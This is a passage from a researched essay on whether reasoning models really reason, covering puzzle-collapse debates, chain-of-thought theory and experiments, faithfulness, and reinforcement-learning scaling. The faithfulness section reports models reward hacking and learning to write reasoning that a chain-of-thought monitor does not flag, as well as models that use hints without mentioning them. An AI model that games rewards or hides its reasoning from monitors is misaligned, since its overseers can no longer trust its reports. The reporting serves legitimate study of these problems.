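To move *n* disks, a solver moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves,

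M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1

which works out to 2^*n* − 1. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table assumes about 10 tokens per move, and the last column gives the chance of a flawless list if each move has a 99.9% chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
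| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The last column uses LeCun's formula for compounding errors, which fits puzzles like this one. If a model made one mistake in a thousand moves, its chance of solving the puzzle would drop from 77% to 2% with four more disks. So a sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle.

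But Claude's success rate fell more steeply than a steady error rate per move would predict. It solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. If its success rate at seven disks was 75%, a steady error rate would have given about 56% at eight. Its mistakes also came sooner on larger puzzles. With 10 disks it could get through more than 100 moves, but with 12 it went wrong before move 50. Something other than the number of moves was therefore making each move less reliable.

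### Length limits and unfinished lists

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later described it as "obvious satire" that many readers had taken for serious research (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The paper contained mistakes, but some of its objections were sound.

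One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. With 64,000 tokens, a model can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues had originally tested puzzles above this limit, but removed those results from a revised version of their paper. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, though, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain these failures too. It assumed that a model wrote out the full list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. Lawsen dropped the assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this.

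Lawsen also argued that models chose not to finish. In one rerun, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Apple's checker would mark such an answer wrong even if the model could have continued correctly. Stopping early may explain some of the short outputs on large puzzles, but not wrong moves near the beginning. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

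Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this objection more directly by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Its token use per request also fell once the puzzles were too large for it, even though it no longer had to write a long list of moves. The length of that list therefore can't fully explain the drop in token use. However, the test adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out the next step from a half-finished position each time.

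Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated Apple's test with up to eight disks and saw the same collapse, though no answer reached their limit of 30,000 tokens. They then let models move one disk at a time, with a program that showed the new position and blocked illegal moves. The models failed with even fewer disks and often looped. But the second test used Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.1 without their reasoning modes, and the researchers ran each test only once, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models.

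### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's strongest objection was that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Apple dropped them from the revised paper. Its researchers replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. So the objection invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but not the failures on smaller puzzles.

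Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable versions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle that Apple's models had failed. It also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is easier than its size suggests because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 trips. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

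These results are evidence against a general limit on answer length. Gemini could write nearly 200 correct trips when each repeated the same pattern, but failed on crossings that needed far fewer trips. The early failures on River Crossing were also a weakness of particular models, since another reasoning model available at about the same time didn't share it.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked Claude, o3 and Gemini models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. They could evidently produce the general method, so their failure to list the moves doesn't show that they lacked it.

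Apple's researchers answered that the program is so common in training data that a model may recall it. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which a teacher bans integration software to find out whether students can integrate. This defence is fair, because they were measuring whether a model can carry out the procedure, and Lawsen's test shows only that it can state it.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, later used a task that models couldn't have memorised. They generated random logical formulas made of many small terms. At each step, a model received the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and had to cancel the effect of the known terms and identify the next one.

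| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 known terms, no code | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 known terms, no code | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 known terms, no code | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 127 known terms, with code | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 known terms, with code | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would be right about once in 220 tries. The models could therefore devise a working method for an unfamiliar problem but couldn't carry it out at length by themselves. Koplow and colleagues also found a result close to the one Apple got when it supplied the procedure. They let two small Qwen reasoning models solve one step by writing and running a program, then left the program in view but stopped them from running it on the next step. Both models got fewer than 1% of answers right.

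### Marcus and Lambert

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that the models Apple tested had failed to generalise beyond their training examples, a problem he had described since 1998. He found the failures on Tower of Hanoi especially embarrassing because many programs that solve it are freely available online and Herbert Simon had solved it with AI in 1957. He argued that a model's success with four disks can mislead people into thinking it has a general solution.

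The comparison with Marcus's old experiment is only partly right. His networks, trained on even numbers, never learned the rule for odd ones. The reasoning models can write the general rule as a program and follow it for several disks. They lose accuracy as the task gets longer or larger, so they find the rule but don't apply it reliably. Marcus could answer that having a rule means being able to apply it at any size, as an ordinary program does.

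In 2026, Marcus claimed in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a Tufts University study vindicated Apple. In the study, a hybrid system with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best competing model. But the competing models were designed to control robots, and the three-disk puzzle takes only seven moves, a size that the reasoning models Apple tested handled easily. The study therefore provides little evidence about those models' collapse at eight disks.

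Nathan Lambert drew the opposite conclusion in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025). He argued that particular failures can't prove that reasoning is absent, and that solving small, contained problems is enough to show that it exists. He compared the models' falling effort to a student leaving a very hard exam early. He also said that models couldn't output enough tokens to solve Tower of Hanoi, which is true only of the largest puzzles. His first argument is stronger, but it doesn't settle how general the reasoning is, which was Apple's main question.

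Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that the laboratory of Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, published results similar to Apple's. Linzen wants AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

### Do newer models still fail?

In July 2026, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue". The article doesn't explain the quirk or give test results.

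In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching, but a small, steady error rate can also produce one. All six models are older than GPT-5.5, so the study can't test Bubeck's claim.

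Koplow and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy collapsed without code. Their task isn't one of Apple's puzzles, so Bubeck could still be right about those. But if he meant that newer models can carry out long exact procedures in general, this result contradicts him. Running Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 and later models, without tools and with enough room for the answer, would settle whether he is right about the puzzles.

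Newer models can solve larger Blocks World puzzles. Claude and DeepSeek's models scored zero on puzzles with 30 blocks in Apple's tests, whereas Gemini 3 Pro sometimes solved puzzles with over 100 blocks in tests by Bohnet and colleagues.

### People make these mistakes too

Marcus conceded that many people go wrong with eight disks. If such a failure proved that a system can't reason, it would prove that those people can't either. He replied that people fail because they lack memory, whereas a computer has gigabytes of it. But most of a model's stored information is what it learned in training. Apple asked for a list of moves rather than positions, so the model has to work out from the text so far where the disks are after 200 moves. The closest human equivalent, which Apple didn't test, would be writing out all 255 moves without looking at the pegs.

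Iman Mirzadeh, one of Apple's lead researchers, told Marcus that the models got no further with a supplied procedure than with their own. He said the argument didn't depend on people having no limits. A patient person with a pencil and time to check each move would probably do better with the instructions than without them. This difference between people and models is more informative than the number of disks at which either fails.

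It also connects reasoning models with earlier language models. Reinforcement learning taught them to write and check more, but it didn't add a component that executes a procedure exactly, as a computer executes a program. Kambhampati describes the result as an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, which newer models have pushed further out. On that account, the puzzles show that reasoning models compute in much the same way as earlier language models but can follow more steps.

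The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models looks larger once they can run code. In Koplow and colleagues' tests of small Qwen models, the non-reasoning versions improved with code but still lost accuracy as the formulas grew, while the larger reasoning model stayed almost perfect.

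## What the written reasoning contributes to the answer

The assumption that reasoning models reach their answers through the long text they write first combines three claims. The weakest is that the extra tokens have a causal effect, so the model would do worse without them. A stronger claim is that their meaning matters, so other words of the same length wouldn't work as well. The strongest is that the text is faithful, meaning that it reports the computation that produced the answer. Text can be useful without being faithful, as when a student's working helps them solve a problem but omits that they also looked at the answer key.

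### Why writing down steps helps

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many operations at once, but an operation that uses the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces the next token.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps. If the ball starts under cup 2, swapping 2 and 5 moves it to 5, swapping 1 and 3 leaves it there, and swapping 5 and 4 moves it to 4. A model that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all 1,000 swaps within its layers, but a model that writes down the ball's position after every swap can read the last position from its own text and only has to apply one swap at a time.

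Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any computation made of *T* elementary logical operations if it writes *T* intermediate tokens. In their construction, the network looks up two earlier results, combines them and writes the new result as a token. That token is fed back into the first layer, where the next operation can use it.

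How much a transformer gains depends on how many tokens it writes, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that split into parallel work, which excludes tracking the ball through lists of any length |
| About log *n* | Little more |
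| About *n* | Anything that requires updating one of a fixed set of states at each step, such as the ball's position |
| About *n*² | Also decide whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

The limits on immediate answers depend on conjectures that are widely believed but unproved, and the positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. A network with dozens of layers could in principle combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds. So we can't determine from the theorems how long an input must be before a real model has to write out its reasoning.

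Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on a similar task, which was to work out the combined effect of many reorderings of five objects. Without intermediate steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Models that wrote the steps could solve the task. Models that received the intermediate results as extra training targets, but couldn't write them down before answering, did not solve it well. The advantage therefore came from writing the steps, not just from the extra information in training.

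This answers LeCun's objection about fixed computation per token, because a model that writes more can take more steps that build on earlier ones. But the theorems are about the architecture, not reinforcement learning, so they apply to GPT-4 as much as to o1. They prove that some setting of the network's weights would solve the problem, but not that training will find it. Reinforcement learning may have taught models to make better use of a capacity they already had.

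### Dots instead of words

Intermediate tokens can help even if they contain no results. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualifies because both columns of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, which leaves zero when the carry is dropped.

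When given 12 three-digit entries, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to chance, despite training for five times as many passes through the data. A model that first produced a row of dots was right 100% of the time. The network can use each dot to add one pair of entries, and a later layer can check whether a third entry completes the sum.

The dots let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't raise the limit on dependent steps, because a dot looks the same whatever the network has computed. They wouldn't be enough to follow the ball through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. It was also hard to train models to use them. Models trained on dots alone reached only about 71% accuracy on slightly longer lists. The method worked only when the training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Commercial models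 from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on common tests.

Some larger models now answer more accurately when given filler such as dots, even without being trained to use it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek-V3 small systems of equations and told it to answer without writing out any working. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when they put filler between the question and the answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. Neither model had been through reinforcement learning for long chains of thought. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, which had been through such training, improving its accuracy from 31% to 46% with its written reasoning switched off.

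Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the network was computing at the dots. They translated its internal state at each position into the token that state most resembled. For questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

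They also used simpler sums that required only one fact, and copied the model's internal state at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely to the 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So tokens that mean nothing to a reader can affect the answer.

When DeepSeek-V3 solved the equations in words, each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. With dots, the computation looked more like that of an immediate answer, spread over more positions. At least on this task, then, written reasoning did more than provide extra positions for computation.

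### Training on the wrong reasoning

Kambhampati's group tested whether reasoning has to be correct to be useful. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a log of a search for the shortest path, and the path itself. The logs came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

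*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* has exact rules, so a program can check every line of a log, which nobody can do with pages of English from DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers trained a second set of networks on data that paired each maze with its own correct path but with the log from a different maze. They then trained all the networks further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths.

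| Training mazes and logs | Mazes solved, before and after GRPO | Valid logs among solved mazes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One route between any two points, correct logs | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| One route between any two points, swapped logs | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Randomly placed walls, correct logs | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Randomly placed walls, swapped logs | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

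A network trained on the first type of maze without logs solved only 10%, so the logs helped a lot, even when they described the wrong maze. They probably allowed the network to do more computation, as the dots did. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped logs rose. The researchers concluded that consistency in the logs mattered more than correctness.

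In the third row, reinforcement learning made the answers much better and the logs much worse. This was possible because the reward depended only on the path. However, one illegal entry in thousands of tokens was enough to make a log invalid, and a log with a single error may still have been useful.

These were small networks trained only on mazes, although the group got broadly similar results when it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. The experiment also swapped the logs during training, so it did not test whether a model that had learned from correct reasoning relies on what it writes. Replacing such a model's text while it is answering would test that. The results show that intermediate text can be useful even when it is meaningless, but R1's text may still be meaningful.

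### Steps that barely affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, examined the reasoning of existing models one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

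score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

If changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 20% when they aren't, the score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30), or 0.16. The second measurement matters because a step can look useless when an earlier one already contains the same information.

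Zhao and colleagues called steps with scores of 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, an Nvidia model. Some were self-checks like those that made R1-Zero famous. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's reasoning and asked it for the answer again, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

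Calling low-scoring steps "decorative" is probably too strong. The score is based only on the answer the model gives if it has to stop right after the step. A sentence such as "this isn't working, so try a substitution" may not affect that answer, but it can change everything the model writes next. Removing the sentence from a finished text doesn't test this, because the steps that followed from it remain. A check that finds no mistake also gets a low score, though it may have been worth making.

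Self-checks may also be more useful on harder problems. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that self-checks become more frequent as difficulty increases, and that models that make them are less likely to get stuck repeating themselves on complex problems. This is only a correlation, since these models may differ in other ways.

Does reinforcement learning make the reasoning matter more? Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. To measure the causal importance of its reasoning, they cut each chain of thought off after every token and made the model answer. If *p*ₖ is the probability of its final answer after *k* of the *T* tokens, then

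importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_*T*)

JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here, each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer and not giving it. JS is zero when *p*ₖ and *p*_*T* are equal, so the importance is zero if the model is just as likely to give the answer before it writes anything as it is afterwards.

During training, importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also asked another model to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, and this became harder on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

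They then trained the model to answer without reasoning first. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, this worked about as well, averaging 5 points better. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. So reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers even when its chain of thought contributes nothing, but on some tasks the written reasoning clearly helps.

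The problem was fairly easy to fix. On eight of the tasks where the reasoning hardly mattered, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning. Importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was also higher. Adding importance to the reward also raised importance, without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek's human-edited examples may have had a similar effect on R1, but none of these studies measured that.

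### Whether the text reports the computation

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out the real reason for it. In one common test, researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models' rate of mentioning such hints was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

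Training can make this worse. Brauer and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of reward hacking by Baker and others. A model reward hacks when it earns its reward without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that just prints the expected test outputs. The study found that strong training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought can produce a model that still reward hacks but writes reasoning that the monitor does not flag.

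OpenAI had given a similar reason for leaving o1's raw chains of thought alone. Training can therefore change what a model writes without changing its behaviour to match. Ordinary RLVR doesn't penalise the text in this way, but it doesn't reward honesty either. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful reasoning.

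The formal results give some grounds for optimism about monitoring models on hard problems. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the network can take internally, the model has to put intermediate results into its text, where someone can look for them. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and others, who found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task requires a chain of thought. But a model could still write its results in a form that people can't read. It could also do something simple, such as using a hint, without writing about it.

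Readers may trust a model's written reasoning more than they should. In *Position*, a paper that argues against calling this text thinking, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which people saw a model's answers with or without its reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were more likely to accept the answer, even when it was wrong.

### Jogging the memory or thinking aloud

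In 2024, Kambhampati's group called o1 an approximate reasoner, in contrast to earlier models that retrieved their answers. In 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models also do "approximate retrieval", which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the intermediate tokens fill the model's context with text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. He compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory, when the exact words hardly matter.

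Kambhampati and colleagues put a version of this idea into a formula. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* such that

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to produce a suitable *A* for each task. *A* doesn't have to make sense to people. Strings of gibberish, for example, can get chatbots to ignore their safety training. The group presented this idea as a speculation worth investigating.

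The formula is also true when *A* is a correct step-by-step solution, so it can't show whether the model is retrieving or reasoning. The claim that the words hardly matter is easier to test, and the results with the dots and the swapped logs support it. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, changing a number in a high-scoring step did change the answer, so the content of at least some steps matters. Brauer and colleagues' equations are also hard to explain as retrieval, because the model couldn't have stored the values in advance and had to compute them from numbers in the prompt.

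Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves familiar steps one at a time and joins them, and he may well be right. But each step would then have to fit the result of the previous one, so the words would still matter, and the process would be hard to distinguish from following a procedure unreliably.

OpenAI's Bubeck takes the opposite view. When Quanta Magazine asked how an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, he said, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." He suggested that people read the chain of thought, which he said OpenAI had released. OpenAI had actually released a summary, rewritten by two experts with the help of another OpenAI model, so outsiders can't compare the original chain of thought with the computation that produced the proof.

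Even the original text would be weak evidence by itself. A model trained on human writing tends to sound like a person, whether or not it works like one. On many of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the model was already set to give its answer before it wrote any reasoning. People also justify conclusions they have already reached, so reasoning like a human wouldn't guarantee a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

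Most of these experiments used small models or fairly easy problems, which a model can often solve without writing out its reasoning. They can't rule out that OpenAI's newest models depend on every important step of a long proof, as Bubeck's account implies. A good test would be to replace one intermediate result in a model's reasoning on a hard new problem with a false one and let it continue. If the model works out its answer from the written steps, it should either use the false result or correct it. If the text only helps it retrieve what it learned in training, the change should usually make no difference. Anyone with enough computing power could try this on an open model such as Kimi K2.6, but only OpenAI can run it on the original reasoning behind its proofs.

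## How much of the progress came from reinforcement learning

The experiments on small models can't show what drove progress at the leading AI companies. Between 2024 and 2026, these companies expanded reinforcement learning, let their models write longer answers and improved their base models, often at the same time. If reasoning training is a new paradigm, it should account for much of the progress, and models should keep improving as companies spend more on it.

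### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, doubts that it can keep paying off for long. One of his reasons, given in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, is that a model learns very little from being told whether an answer was right. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the result of one attempt carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

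bits of information. One bit is what a fair coin toss tells you.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a success provides about ten bits of information, but there are about 999 failures for each success, and each failure provides almost none. An attempt may also run to 10,000 tokens or more.

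In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token. Ord estimates that each token provides roughly 3 bits of information. He checks this against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the network has 3 bits of storage for each token. The check is rough, since storage isn't the same as learning, but a rough figure is enough to compare pretraining with reinforcement learning. A text of 10,000 tokens provides about 30,000 bits in pretraining and at most one bit in reinforcement learning.

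Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He compared reinforcement learning to sucking supervision through a straw, and said it applies the single result to every token in the answer, including the mistaken steps.

The argument also helps explain why distillation worked so well for DeepSeek. A small model trained to imitate R1's text gets a training signal at every token, while one trained by reinforcement learning has to learn the same things from the results of its own attempts.

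But the amount of information is a poor measure of what training achieves. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, so the checks on its answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, while Ord estimates that its base model had received about 44 trillion bits. This training still raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The usual reply to Ord and Karpathy is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining record details such as which synonym an author preferred or what a character is called, whereas the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. If a model has learned two methods but usually uses the worse one, getting it to switch takes very little information, far less than teaching it either method from scratch. So the reply is most convincing if the base model already has the methods, as people who regard reinforcement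 learning as elicitation believe.

But a model can also get around this limit, because the reward is only what it learns from outside, and a learner can work out a great deal from a few facts. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and learned the rest by playing against itself.

### How much computation went into it

The first reasoning models needed little extra computation. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for R1 cost around $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero was lower still, at about 4% of the chip time it reported for training V3.

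Companies quickly increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training computation and the amount of reasoning done when answering by another factor of ten, and still saw clear gains. In July, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 by reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

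Such jumps add relatively little computation only at first. If reinforcement learning uses 4% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by about a third, and the next tenfold increase more than triples it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that jumps like the one from o1 to o3 could continue for perhaps a year before reinforcement learning reached the limits on the largest training runs.

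Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from longer answers. Each tenfold increase in training raised scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in the computation used to answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at the time of answering therefore typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 4% as much computation as pretraining, so a 10,000-fold increase would take 400 times as much as pretraining. Ord concluded that most future gains from this method would have to come from writing more tokens, which makes the model more expensive each time someone uses it.

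His figures come from a few graphs by one company, and they describe its training methods at the time. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied the methods themselves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), which used more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. They found that a model's success rate *R* follows an S-shaped curve as training computation *C* grows:

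*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Take a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 70%, and let *C*_mid be 10,000 chip-hours and *B* be 1:

| Chip-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.6% |
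| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 66.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.6% |

Two of the tenfold increases add 16 points each, and the last adds three. Someone who saw only the middle of the curve would draw a straight line through it, as in OpenAI's graphs for o1, and expect the trend to continue.

Many details of the training method changed how fast a model approached its performance ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. A larger model or a higher limit on answer length could raise it. The curve therefore describes one model trained with one method on one kind of problem, and once it flattens, something else has to change before more training helps. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to replace pretraining with reinforcement learning alone, but much less of one for a company that improves its base model every few months.

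### Better training or longer answers?

Ord also tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He compared models before and after reasoning training at about the same answer length and attributed the difference in scores to training. He attributed the further improvement when the trained model wrote longer answers to length. On the benchmarks he examined, length accounted for most of the gain.

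The trouble with this method is that the result depends on which change comes first. Here are some invented scores:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 22% |
| After training | 30% | 70% |

Ord's procedure goes down the first column and then across, so it measures the gain from training before the gain from length. In that order, training adds 10 points and length adds 40, which attributes 80% of the 50-point gain to length. In the reverse order, length adds 2 points and training adds 48, which attributes only 4% of the same gain to length.

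Real models behave rather like this. Epoch AI noted that models like the original GPT-4 gain little from being asked to think longer, and DeepSeek's majority vote among 16 answers by GPT-4o barely improved its score. Much of what reinforcement learning taught reasoning models was how to use a long answer. Ord's split is still useful for estimating what a given score will cost to produce, because the trained model has to write a long answer again for every user. But it doesn't show that the model could have reached the same score without the training.

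Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the view that companies have made progress by spending more and more on each answer. A commenter there suggested checking whether the cost of answering grows faster than the length of the tasks models can complete. If a model finishes a task twice as long for twice the money, the cost per hour of work hasn't risen.

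### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, five months before o1 came out. The date is uncertain because there are so few leading models to fit a line through, but it means that causes other than reasoning models may have contributed. Since reasoning models arrived, the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 6 for models that don't reason.

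In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both accelerations if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. Others attribute the second acceleration to AI agents helping with research. The timing alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

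Figures on pretraining released in November and December 2026 give much better evidence. A base model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the logarithm of the perplexity used in the Tsinghua study, and lower is better. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It can therefore show how much a model improved without a better base. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

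| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model but no reasoning training, gained only 10 points. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, the index rose from 130 to 140, again with little change in the loss.

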